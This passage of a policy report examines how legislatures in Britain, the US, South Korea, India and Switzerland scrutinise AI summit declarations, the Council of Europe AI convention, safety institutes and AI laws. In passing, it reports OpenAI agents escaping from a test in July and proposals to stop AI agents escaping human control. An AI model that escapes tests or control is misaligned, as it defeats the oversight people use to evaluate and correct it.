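The Commons can legally block a treaty indefinitely, but it has never voted against one under the Act, partly because the Act does not guarantee it a debate and the government controls most of its time. The Lords objected for the first time in January 2024, when they voted that Britain should not ratify its asylum treaty with Rwanda until the promised protections were in place. The government ratified it three months later. Ministers can also skip the procedure in cases they consider exceptional, unless either House has already voted against the treaty.

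Neither House can amend a treaty, but a treaty does not change British law by itself. If ministers need new legislation to comply, they have to introduce a bill, which members can amend. If ministers decide that existing law is enough, Parliament has only the 21 days to consider the treaty. Members can therefore find out how much say Parliament will have by asking which laws the government expects to change.

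Parliament might never scrutinise the declaration on private companies, because the government can submit it at ratification, after the 21 days have run out. By contrast, the European Commission attached a draft of the EU's declaration to the proposal for joining the convention, according to EU Monitor, so MEPs could read it before they voted. A British committee could ask for the same. It should also ask ministers to promise to tell Parliament about any later change, since a country can amend its declaration at any time and the 21-day rule would probably not apply.

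### The United States and France

In Britain a treaty goes through unless somebody objects. In the United States and France, the government has to win a vote.

To ratify a treaty, an American president needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting, which means 67 if all 100 take part. In December 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for a UN convention on the rights of disabled people, five votes short of the number required. President Joe Biden's administration signed the AI convention in 2024, but Doughty Street Chambers thinks the United States may never ratify it because treaties are hard to get through the Senate. Senators often make a treaty more acceptable by attaching reservations, which exempt the country from particular duties. That would be harder with the AI convention, because the only reservation it allows concerns the division of powers in federal states.

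The French constitution requires a law to approve several kinds of treaty, including those that commit public money or change matters reserved for legislation. Deputies and senators cannot rewrite the treaty, but they can reject the bill approving it. In March 2024 the Senate voted 211 to 44 against the EU's trade agreement with Canada, which the National Assembly had narrowly approved in 2019. The government could have sent the bill back to the Assembly, which can overrule the Senate, but it risked losing there too. The bill stalled, and most of the agreement continued to apply provisionally. So even a parliament with a veto may have less effect than expected. French members have not had a vote on the AI convention, because the EU joined it and France did not.

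### Why governments prefer declarations

Governments can agree a declaration much faster than a treaty. They agreed the Bletchley Declaration about five months after Sunak announced the summit. The Council of Europe's experts finished their paper on what an AI treaty might contain in December 2021, ministers adopted the treaty in May 2024, and in October 2026 it was still four ratifications short of entering into force. The treaty will also be slow to update, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, whereas governments can write a new declaration at each summit.

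A declaration can also include countries that would be unlikely to join a treaty. China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but took no part in negotiating the convention. It cannot join until the convention has entered into force and all the parties have agreed to invite it.

Governments also have less admirable reasons for choosing a declaration over a treaty. A declaration spares ministers a vote at home and a progress report afterwards. It may be the only realistic choice for an American president who lacks the 67 Senate votes a treaty needs. Burnham will face similar pressures when he decides what form the Manchester Compact should take.

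The democratic objection is that ministers can settle national policy abroad before legislators have seen it, and that a text nobody voted on may shape later rules. The Bletchley Declaration has already done this to some extent. The Council of Europe's explanatory report lists it among the political statements that inspired the convention's negotiators.

Ministers can fairly argue that a declaration takes little power away from parliament. Members can still pass laws that contradict it, and the next government can drop it, whereas a treaty lasts until a government formally withdraws. This argument works well for general principles but is weaker when the text commits money, arranges for governments to share sensitive information or sets standards that companies will follow in practice. For those texts, ministers could send parliament a draft and a short explanation before the summit without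 giving it a veto.

### What the institutes do abroad

Officials at the national AI institutes do much of the technical work that leaders announce at summits. The network that leaders proposed in Seoul began with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Several members have separately tested the same models and compared their results, starting with language models in various languages and later moving to AI agents. These comparisons are useful because a test that produces different results in London and Tokyo is a poor basis for an international rule. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from its name, and Britain became its coordinator.

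No treaty created the network, so no legislature had to approve it. Members of parliament can ask their own institute what it contributed, but nobody can call the network as a whole to a hearing.

AISI also provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain had led the effort, alongside Bengio, to launch the latest edition in India. Bengio and the other writers decide what the report says, which protects the science from ministers who might prefer milder conclusions. It also means that a British minister can answer for the secretariat's budget and staff but not for the findings. A committee with questions about the findings would do better to invite Bengio, although he could decline because he works in Canada.

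Drafting the international standards that AISI is due to publish before the Miami summit is more political than testing a model and reporting the results, because AISI is helping to decide how developers ought to behave. If G20 leaders endorsed the standards, regulators might copy them into law and customers might write them into contracts, all without a vote in Parliament. AISI also depends on developers' goodwill, which gives it a reason to avoid standards they dislike. Members could ask which companies and governments saw a draft, what AISI changed at their request, and who will revise the standards when models improve.

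### Who answers for this work

Narayan answers to Parliament for AISI. Since July 2026 he has held a joint post in the Cabinet Office and the business department, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights. He now attends Cabinet, which should help him get decisions from colleagues. But because his post spans two departments, each department and the committees that scrutinise it could assume that the other is dealing with AISI's work abroad.

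A similar problem affects the convention. When Onwurah asked Narayan in February who was responsible for the ethics of AI across government, he said that each department was responsible for its own use and that another minister oversaw AI in public services. She then asked what powers the Government Digital Service had to enforce the common standards it sets. Narayan did not know and offered to reply in writing. Yet the convention is strictest about public authorities' use of AI. Before Britain ratifies, a committee could ask which single minister will answer for compliance and which independent body will check it.

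An annual report to Parliament would make AISI's international work easier to scrutinise and would take little effort to produce. It could cover the joint tests AISI took part in, the kinds of information it shared and with whom, what the work cost, and any standards it helped to write.

### What legislators do together

Legislators have their own international bodies, the largest of which is the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU). About 180 national parliaments belong to it, including China's National People's Congress but not the US Congress. In March 2024 IPU members adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons and AI. In October 2024 they adopted another on AI's impact on democracy, human rights and the rule of law, urging parliaments to legislate on AI and build up the expertise to oversee it.

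These resolutions are not binding. Under the IPU's statutes, each member parliament should bring them before its own house, pass them to its government and report back on the results, but it faces no penalty if it does not. They are probably most useful in small parliaments with few staff, where a member can quote an agreed text instead of writing one. Any MP can ask a minister whether the government has received the October resolution and what it has done in response.

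The European Parliament passed its own resolution on 12 November 2026, by 405 votes to 133 with 60 abstentions. The resolution called for an international agreement on technologies that affect global security, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Unlike the MEPs' vote on the convention, it had no legal effect, and the Commission can ignore it.

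The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), whose members sit in the national parliaments of the Council's member states, helped advance the Council's treaty on AI but did not initiate it. The Council's ministers had set up a committee to study the idea of a treaty in 2019. In October 2020, PACE adopted Resolution 2341 on the democratic governance of AI, along with a recommendation that ministers work towards a binding treaty. The treaty's explanatory report lists both among the documents that negotiators took into account.

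The Assembly also had a formal role at the end, because it must give an opinion before ministers adopt a Council of Europe treaty. Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed the text on behalf of the Assembly's legal affairs committee. The Assembly then approved its opinion unanimously, but regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". Ministers' representatives approved the draft on 30 April, two weeks after Ævarsdóttir's report, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. The final text still lets each country choose how to deal with private companies. By the time the Assembly was consulted, it was too late to reopen a compromise that dozens of governments had already accepted.

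National parliaments can still secure much of what the Assembly failed to get, because each country makes its own declaration on private companies. At a conference in the UK Parliament in December 2025, Council of Europe officials encouraged national parliaments to take more responsibility for AI, as MLex's *Regulate AI to protect democracy, Council of Europe tells national parliaments* (2025) reports. Members of the Joint Committee on Human Rights had discussed the convention on a visit to Strasbourg, where the Council is based, before Swayne questioned Narayan about it. If the committee's members persuade the government to make the same choice as Norway, the convention's main duties will cover private companies in Britain too.

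## Scrutiny in the United States, South Korea, India and Switzerland

Most leading AI developers are based in the United States, where Congress can summon their executives and pass laws that bind them. South Korea and India have hosted AI summits, and Switzerland will host the next one. A host government sets the agenda and leads the negotiations on the summit text, so its parliament can question the people who know most about that text.

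### What Congress learns about summit declarations

Summit declarations are not treaties, so senators had no formal say when the United States endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, refused to sign in Paris and then endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

Congress has a right to information that the UK Parliament lacks. Since September 2023 the State Department has had to send it the text of any non-binding instrument with other governments that could significantly affect American foreign policy. The Lords International Agreements Committee asked for something similar in Britain in 2025. The State Department judges which instruments are significant, and might decide that a declaration of general principles is not. But it must also report any instrument that the chair or the senior opposition member of either chamber's foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. Summit declarations are public,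 so this right is most useful for less visible arrangements, such as an agreement between testing institutes to share results.

US senators did much of their early work on AI in private. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, invited technology executives, researchers and campaigners to a series of closed AI Insight Forums. The forums led to a roadmap for legislation, which Schumer and three colleagues published a week before the Seoul summit. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call the secrecy "a consequential mistake". They had objected to it in a letter to Schumer in June 2023.

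Executives may speak more frankly in private, and Schumer wanted support from both parties. But closed meetings leave no public transcript, so nobody can check what the companies told senators in autumn 2023 against later events, as British members can with Clifford's evidence from that year.

### The American testing body

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is Congress's closest link to the summit series. Vice President Kamala Harris announced its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, while she was in Britain for the Bletchley summit. Because the executive created CAISI, a later administration could close it without asking Congress. In June 2026 FedScoop reported that CAISI still had no formal authorisation from Congress.

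Members of both parties have been trying to change this since 2024. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Tech Leaders, AI Innovators Underscore Importance of AI Safety Institute* describes a letter in which more than 45 organisations urged senators to make the institute permanent. The bill the organisations supported did not become law. Its sponsors, the Republican Todd Young and the Democrat Maria Cantwell, reintroduced it in February 2026, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026), from Senator Young's office.

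The House of Representatives worked on a separate bill. At a hearing on 14 January 2026, members asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about CAISI, and he agreed that it would benefit from more resources. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought it probably needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. MeriTalk reports that his plan to put CAISI into law built on the recommendations of a bipartisan AI task force he had co-led in the previous Congress.

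On 25 June the House Science Committee approved his bill by 29 votes to 0.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as Obernolte drafted it, would let the centre sign voluntary agreements with developers to test their models for national security risks. The centre would have no "regulatory, rulemaking, or enforcement authority", so a developer could refuse a test without penalty. It could also share information with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries that American law treats as adversaries.

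The draft would do little to help Congress check whether companies cooperate. CAISI could publish its own evaluations, but it would need a developer's consent to publish anything the developer had given it, and no government could use that information to regulate the developer. Legislators would get a yearly report on the centre's budget, goals and staffing and on foreign competition, but the draft does not require the report to list which developers submitted their models and which refused. British parliamentarians have been requesting that information since 2024, and Congress could still add the requirement to the bill.

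Before voting, the committee added a duty for CAISI to assess trends in autonomous AI research and development. Burnham warned MPs about this kind of research five months later. The committee also approved nine other bills on AI and data centres that day. According to the committee's summaries, none of the nine would impose requirements on developers, and the one on reporting flaws in AI systems would set up a voluntary programme.

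The unanimous vote left the hardest question, funding, for later. Congress had appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, half of a two-year, $10 million loan brought its funding to about $15 million. The bill would authorise up to $20 million a year, but Congress would set the actual amount in separate spending bills. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit of 15 on technical experts the centre could hire under special pay rules. He said nobody yet knew the right figures.

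A sunset clause would end the centre's legal basis after five years. This would force Congress to re-examine it, but might make it harder to recruit people who want a secure job.

### Letters and subpoenas

Congress has no equivalent of the written question, so members send letters, which the administration can ignore. In August 2026 Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democratic senators wrote to the Trump administration about its voluntary system for reviewing models before release. They asked how officials judge whether a model threatens national security, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office.

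*Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) reports that in September Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the administration was testing powerful models. In a classified briefing, officials can discuss details they would not discuss in public, such as how a model might help an attacker. Senators could use those details when deciding how to vote, but could not repeat them to voters.

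Democrats were in the minority when they sent these requests, so they could not issue subpoenas on their own. They won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, and from January 2027 their committee chairs will be able to demand documents that British MPs have struggled to obtain. For example, a committee could subpoena the unredacted METR report that Anthropic refused to give Byrne. Anthropic could negotiate over confidentiality, but because it is based in San Francisco, it would risk prosecution for contempt of Congress if it refused outright.

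A subpoena is less effective against the administration. The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it is unlikely to charge officials who withheld papers on the president's instructions. Committees can sue, but this often takes years. Congress may therefore find it easier to learn what happened during CAISI's tests from the companies than from CAISI.

### The vote on state AI laws

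California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made part of the Seoul commitments binding. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California.

Congress came close to preventing state AI laws in 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on them. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and that the country needed to stay ahead of China. Opponents replied that Congress had no rules of its own to replace the states' laws. According to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, a majority of Republican governors wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium, as did parents whose children had died because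 of online harms.

On 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the AI moratorium from the budget reconciliation bill. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* names the amendment's sponsors as Cantwell and the Republican Marsha Blackburn. According to Inside Privacy, the vote took place during a 27-hour session on the bill, which became law without the moratorium three days later.

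Senators were less united than the result suggests. Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn collapsed. By November the moratorium's supporters were trying to attach a similar provision to the annual defence bill, this time with President Trump's endorsement, as Senator Markey's office (2025) warned other Democrats. Congress passed the defence bill without the provision. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

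Overriding state law has since become a likely condition of passing a federal safety law. In July 2026 Obernolte and a bipartisan group of colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and incident reports from frontier developers, with heavier duties for larger companies. It would also set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would go further, giving companies a duty of care and letting the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The draft would also override state AI laws.

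This could be a good trade if the federal rules were stronger than California's, since a power to block a release goes well beyond SB 53. But Congress could weaken the federal duties during negotiations and keep the override. According to Transformer, Obernolte's earlier and broader draft, the Great American AI Act, had almost no chance of passing because most Democrats found its override of state laws too broad.

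### Congress after the November elections

Congress did not pass a frontier safety law before the elections, despite that summer's incidents with AI agents. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that in September the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. By the end of the month, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the elections concerned electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless".

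AI then became an issue in the contest to lead the new Democratic majority in the Senate. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer, promised mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and a ban on self-improvement that could let AI agents escape human control. He also wants a bipartisan joint committee on AI (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). A spokesperson for Schumer said Schumer had been preparing an AI agenda for months and that the party would "hit the ground running" in January.

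Other senators prefer a select committee in the Senate alone. Ruben Gallego proposed one after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, according to the senator's office (*Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*). John Hickenlooper repeated the idea in a letter to both candidates for leader, published on 19 November (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). AI affects the work of every standing committee, so a single body could track a company's promises from year to year. But many select and joint committees cannot send bills to the floor, and the standing committees would probably resist giving up that power.

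Van Hollen's plan to revive the Office of Technology Assessment may do more for routine scrutiny. The office's staff gave Congress independent technical advice until 1995, when a new Republican majority closed it to save money. The French Parliament modelled OPECST partly on this office, and OPECST still exists.

Democrats would still need Republican votes to pass a safety law if they won the elections. Hickenlooper expects them to hold at most 56 Senate seats, and ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a Trump veto would take 67 Senate votes, including at least eleven Republicans, and two-thirds of the House. More money for CAISI is easier to obtain, because Congress has to pass spending bills every year and the president cannot veto individual items in them.

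### South Korea's AI Basic Act

When leaders met at the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, South Korea's National Assembly had little more than a week left in its term, and voters had already elected a new Assembly in April. An AI bill that a subcommittee had approved in February 2023 lapsed when the term ended. Britain's Parliament dissolved soon after the summit, so most of the follow-up in both countries fell to the new parliaments.

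The new Assembly legislated quickly. Its science committee merged 19 AI bills into one in November, and the full Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, by 260 votes to 1 with 3 abstentions. Earlier that month, members had impeached the president, Yoon Suk Yeol, after he declared martial law. They could still pass the act because Korean governments have less control over parliamentary time than British ones. Any ten members can introduce a bill, and the opposition held a majority.

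The act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its main provisions are:

- **Advanced models:** developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. A government decree applies this to models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations that also meet other criteria.
- **High-impact AI:** companies have extra duties when they provide AI for uses such as health care, hiring and loan decisions, including risk management and human supervision.
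- **Transparency:** companies must tell people when a product uses generative AI and label realistic fakes.
- **Foreign companies:** large ones without a Korean office must appoint a representative in the country.
- **Testing:** the science minister may operate an AI safety institute, which gives the existing one a basis in law.

The first provision makes part of the Seoul commitments binding by requiring developers to show the ministry that they have assessed their models' risks. But it does not require developers to hold back a model whose risks they cannot reduce, or to let the government test a model before release. The minister can investigate and order a company to correct a breach.

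The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is very small for a large developer. The government also said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. That grace period makes sense for small Korean firms that are still working out which rules apply to them, but the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already had 20 months to prepare. Members will be able to judge the law better once developers have reported to the ministry, and they could ask how many reports it has received so far.

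Each autumn, the committees of South Korea's National Assembly inspect the whole government for up to 30 days, calling ministers, officials and company executives to testify. A witness who stays away without good reason can face up to three years in prison. Even so, the Assembly has difficulty getting people abroad to attend. In December 2025 the science committee called Bom Kim, the American founder of the online retailer Coupang, to a hearing about a leak of data from more than 33 million accounts. Kim did not attend, and the company's interim chief executive answered questions instead.

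### India's summit during a parliamentary recess

India's Parliament was in recess during the New Delhi summit. It adjourned on 13 February 2026, three days before the summit opened, and returned on 9 March. By then Narayan had answered questions about the summit in the UK Parliament.

The recess, a normal part of the budget session, gave committees time to examine each ministry's spending plans. The IT ministry's plans included the IndiaAI Mission, a programme that pays for computing power, training and the country's AI safety institute. The government had budgeted 20 billion rupees for the mission the previous year, then cut this to 8 billion during the year. It planned 10 billion, about $110 million, for the year after the summit. Members had good reason to ask why the government hosting the world's largest AI summit had spent less than half of its AI budget, and how much of the new money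 would go to safety.

A committee's report on spending can't force a change, but the government must report within three months on what it has done about the committee's recommendations. The Lok Sabha, India's lower house, can reduce a ministry's spending request but not increase it, and usually approves most requests without debate.

The Indian government can ratify treaties by itself, and Parliament has no vote on them or on declarations. Parliament's role is to pass any laws a treaty requires. In April 2023 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told the Lok Sabha in a written answer that the government was not considering a law on AI, which was clear enough for members to hold him to. Guidelines that his ministry published in November 2025 also relied mainly on existing laws.

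The ministry has instead made new rules under the Information Technology Act that require online platforms to label AI-generated material. They took effect on 20 February, during the summit. The government must lay such rules before both houses, which can change or cancel them, but the rules apply in the meantime without a vote. India had only voluntary commitments on other AI harms.

Indian committees can summon companies, though they usually question senior officials instead of ministers. In 2019 the IT committee wanted to hear from Jack Dorsey, then the head of Twitter, but had to accept a vice-president. It had more success in January 2025, after Mark Zuckerberg wrongly said that India's government had lost the 2024 election. The committee's chair said he would call Meta to appear, and the company's Indian office apologised within days. Meta could easily admit a factual mistake, but a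 company would have more reason to resist a committee's request for safety test results.

India's parliamentary committees on government assurances are its most useful tool for following up summit promises. If a minister tells either house that he will look into something or provide information later, a committee records the promise and expects him to fulfil it within three months, so members don't have to remember to ask again. Ministers can ask for more time or for the committee to drop the matter, and some promises remain open for years. In Britain, a similar committee could have followed up Lord Vallance's promise to write to Baroness Kramer.

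### Switzerland before Geneva

The Swiss government, the seven-member Federal Council, first said in June 2025 that it wanted to host a summit, according to the council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). President Guy Parmelin confirmed the offer in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027*.

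The Swiss Federal Council said in *AI Summit 2027* (2026) that its existing budget would cover the summit's costs, with contributions from third parties, so it did not need to ask Parliament for a special grant. But both chambers vote on the 2027 budget in December 2026, and they can raise or cut individual items. They can also ask who the third parties are, how much each is paying and what it will get in return. If AI companies help pay for a summit at which governments discuss how to regulate them, the public should know before the summit opens.

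The department for the environment, transport, energy and communications, under Albert Rösti, leads the preparations. Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who used to run the CERN laboratory near Geneva, is the Federal Council's delegate for the summit and will help shape its focus, according to Berufsbildung Schweiz. Rösti can answer to members for policy, but Gianotti may know more about what other countries want, much as Clifford did in Britain.

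The Swiss chambers meet in only four main sessions a year, each lasting about three weeks, which limits the time members have to act before the summit. A member can submit an interpellation, a formal request for information, and the Federal Council normally answers by the next session. To get an answer before the summit, a member should submit the interpellation by the spring session in March. A motion is stronger because it instructs the government to act, but both chambers have to pass it. Members who want to pass one before the summit should ideally submit it in December, so that one chamber can vote in March and the other in June.

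Swiss law also requires the Federal Council to consult the foreign affairs committees on its negotiating mandate before important international negotiations begin. A summit declaration may not count as important enough, but the committees have a good precedent for asking to be consulted.

In 2018 the Federal Council planned to endorse the UN's Global Compact for Migration, which was also non-binding. Many members of parliament objected that it could still influence Swiss policy. The government stayed away from the conference that adopted the compact, and both chambers told it to submit the text to them for approval. Switzerland then abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on the compact that December. This is the clearest example in the four countries of a parliament stopping its government from endorsing a declaration. It would be harder to repeat in Geneva, because Switzerland would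 embarrass itself by refusing to endorse the text of its own summit, so members have more to gain by asking to see the draft early.

Swiss parliamentarians should also get a binding text to examine, the Council of Europe's AI convention, which Switzerland signed in March 2025 and the government plans to ratify. Both chambers would have to approve it, and if it required important new laws, 50,000 citizens could demand a referendum. The government planned to publish draft legislation for consultation by the end of 2026, so the summit may take place while the country is still debating how far the convention should cover private companies.

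The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo. Its Federal National Council is mainly advisory, so Swiss members of parliament may be the last legislators for some time with real powers to question a host government.

### How the powers compare

| Country | Compelling witnesses | Controlling money | Approving treaties | Making the executive reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
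| United States | Committees can subpoena people and companies in the country | Congress sets the amounts | Two-thirds of senators voting must agree | No general duty to answer letters; committees can subpoena officials |
| South Korea | Committees can summon people, who risk prison if they refuse | The Assembly can cut spending but needs the government's consent to raise it | The Assembly must consent to important treaties | Ministers must attend when asked and normally answer written questions within ten days |
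| India | Committees can summon people but usually hear officials, not ministers | The Lok Sabha can cut requests but not raise them | No vote needed | Ministers answer questions; a committee tracks their promises |
| Switzerland | Oversight committees can when examining the government; special inquiry committees have the widest powers | Both chambers can raise or cut spending | Both chambers approve most important treaties, sometimes with a referendum | The government normally answers by the next session; a motion passed by both chambers instructs it to act |

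## Judging whether scrutiny changed anything

A government can answer a committee politely and then do nothing, so members need to follow each recommendation after the reply arrives. They can measure three things:

- **Acceptance:** whether the government agreed to the recommendation in its reply.
- **Implementation:** whether it then did what the committee asked.
- **Influence:** whether it did so because of the committee.

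Governments often accept a committee's recommendation without acting on it, or do what a committee asked when they would have done it anyway. The British government accepted in January 2025 that AI needed its own legislation, but has not introduced a bill. It invited a wide range of countries to the Bletchley summit, as a committee had asked, but might well have done so anyway.

When a committee agrees its report, it can note what would show that the government had carried out each recommendation, such as a bill, a published list or a line in a budget. When the government replies, members can mark each recommendation as accepted, partly accepted, rejected or unanswered. A promise to keep something "under review" counts as unanswered, because nobody can check it. A year later, the committee can look for the evidence it listed and question the minister about whatever is missing. The report's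 influence is hardest to judge, because it depends on what the government would have done without it.

### How often governments follow committees' advice

In the best-known study of this in Britain, the political scientists Meg Russell and Meghan Benton followed seven Commons select committees from 1997 to 2010. They compared the committees' recommendations with the government's replies and later actions, and interviewed people involved. The Nuffield Foundation's *The impact of house of commons select committees* summarises the results. Governments accepted around 40 per cent of recommendations and implemented a similar share. They were more willing to make small changes, but about a third of the recommendations for significant changes also succeeded.

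Committees cannot force a government to act, but a 1993 study of environmental policy by Derek Hawes found that governments went on to accept 60 per cent of recommendations. Hawes also concluded that influence can take a long time and is not always visible.

These percentages give a request for a new leaflet the same weight as a request for a new law, so a committee could raise its score by asking for less, or for things that ministers already planned to do. Russell and Benton found that only about a fifth of recommendations concerned the government's flagship policies, where ministers have most to lose by changing course. Between 2010 and 2015, the Commons Justice Committee influenced penal policy several times, mostly through inquiries into subjects that ministers had neglected, but it had less effect on their main plans.

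The period of the study matters too. Labour governed with a majority throughout the years that Russell and Benton studied, and MPs began electing the chairs of most select committees only in 2010. Elected chairs may have more authority with ministers than the chairs in the study did. AI was also a specialist subject when the Commons science committee began its inquiry, but since 2023 it has become one of the prime minister's main concerns. These studies suggest that this should make ministers more interested in what committees think but harder to persuade.

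### Six recommendations on AI

The table follows six recommendations to the British government, with the position in early December 2026.

| Recommendation | What the government said | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invite a wide range of countries to Bletchley (Commons science committee, August 2023) | Its reply came out two weeks after the summit | 28 countries took part, including China | Implemented; influence unproven |
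| Introduce a tightly focused AI bill (same report) | Left it out of the 2023 King's Speech; a new government accepted the need for legislation in January 2025 | No bill | Accepted late, not implemented |
| Review the gaps in AI regulation (same committee, 2023) | A later Secretary of State promised legislation to close any gaps | One gap found in online safety; no sign of a review across government | Mostly not implemented |
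| Make safety tests compulsory for high-risk, high-impact models (Lords communications committee, February 2024) | Answered a question on compulsory testing in July 2025 by promising AI legislation | Testing is still voluntary | Not implemented |
| Say which models AISI tested before release and which developers refused (Commons science committee, May 2024) | Declined in January 2026 to give a "running commentary" | Ministers have named some models but no refusals | Partly implemented |
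| Pass a broad AI bill and create a regulator (Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026) | Emphasised the role of existing regulators | No bill and no new regulator | Not accepted so far |

Only the first recommendation has a clear record of implementation, and the government had more reason of its own to follow that one than any of the others. These six requests are prominent ones and not a random sample, so this result should not be compared with Russell and Benton's 40 per cent. Their figure for significant changes, about a third, is a fairer comparison, but six cases are too few to show that AI committees do worse, and the last recommendation is less than three months old.

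The request for a bill shows why outcomes should be checked at more than one date. A member would have marked it as rejected in November 2023 and as accepted in January 2025. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's own position also shifted between those dates. In *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, the release on its May 2024 report, the committee said the existing approach, in which each regulator handles AI in its own sector, was the right one. It wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if that approach proved insufficient. Ministers could therefore quote the same committee for or against an immediate bill.

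The latest evidence points away from a British AI law. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December that an AI law was "not something any one country could pass", and that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). This goes further than Burnham, who wants international principles first and national legislation afterwards. A committee could ask which position is government policy, because waiting for Manchester would only delay a bill, whereas Reynolds's argument implies that Britain might never pass one.

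The business committee's November report is missing from the table because the government's reply is not due until January 2027.

### The review of regulatory gaps

The science committee's 2023 request for a review of regulatory gaps was modest. The committee wanted the government to find out whether existing regulators could deal with AI before deciding what new law it needed. A minister could have agreed to this without taking a position on legislation.

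In February 2026, Onwurah asked Narayan about the review and reminded him that Liz Kendall, then the Secretary of State, had promised her committee appropriate legislation to address any gaps. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he had not seen a review of that kind.

Narayan instead described what his department had done about online safety. Its officials had noticed that the Online Safety Act did not cover AI chatbots that neither connect users with each other nor search the live web, and the government had then sought powers to bring them within the law. Onwurah pointed out that this was one gap and asked whether every regulator had reviewed its own area. Narayan said he could not speak for regulators outside his department but would try to write to her. When she suggested that he was perhaps confident about gaps in his own department's area but not elsewhere, he replied,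 "I think that is right."

Narayan had a reasonable defence. He preferred to start from harms that people were experiencing and fix the law where it failed them, and he said most regulators already review their own rules. A single study of every law that might apply to AI would take a long time and could be out of date by the time it was published. But his method works badly for dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, or that fall between two regulators. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July, Onwurah still had to ask Narayan what a developer was required to report, the kind of question a review would have answered.

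Parliament has since done some of the work itself. The human rights committee examined remedies and discrimination, and the business committee listed ten gaps in frontier AI. Neither committee's work can replace a government review, because a minister can ask every regulator for the same information and compare the answers, while a committee relies on whoever gives evidence.

### A reply that took 227 days

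The Commons science committee published its final report on AI governance on 28 May 2024, and the government replied on 10 January 2025, 227 days later. Measured against a two-month deadline of 61 days, the reply was 166 days late. A general election took place in between, and how much of the delay it excuses depends on when the count starts.

| Starting point | Days until the reply | Days beyond two months |
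|---|---|---|
| Report published, 28 May 2024 | 227 | 166 |
| New government took office, 5 July | 189 | 127 |
| New committee had its members, late October | About 80 | About 20 |

The election fully explains the first 38 days, because ministers who were campaigning for re-election could not set policy for their successors. It is also fair to allow the new ministers some time to read a report they had not requested.

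The last row is too generous to the government. Ministers could have replied during the almost five months when the Commons had no science committee, because a government can publish its response itself. The new Secretary of State, Peter Kyle, was also able to discuss his policies before the reply appeared. The transcript of the Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology (non-inquiry session)* (2024) shows that on 5 November he told members about changes he had already made to his department. The reply to the Commons took another 66 days. Ministers may have held it back for a reason unrelated to the election, to fit the AI Opportunities Action Plan, their programme for AI and growth, which they published three days after the reply.

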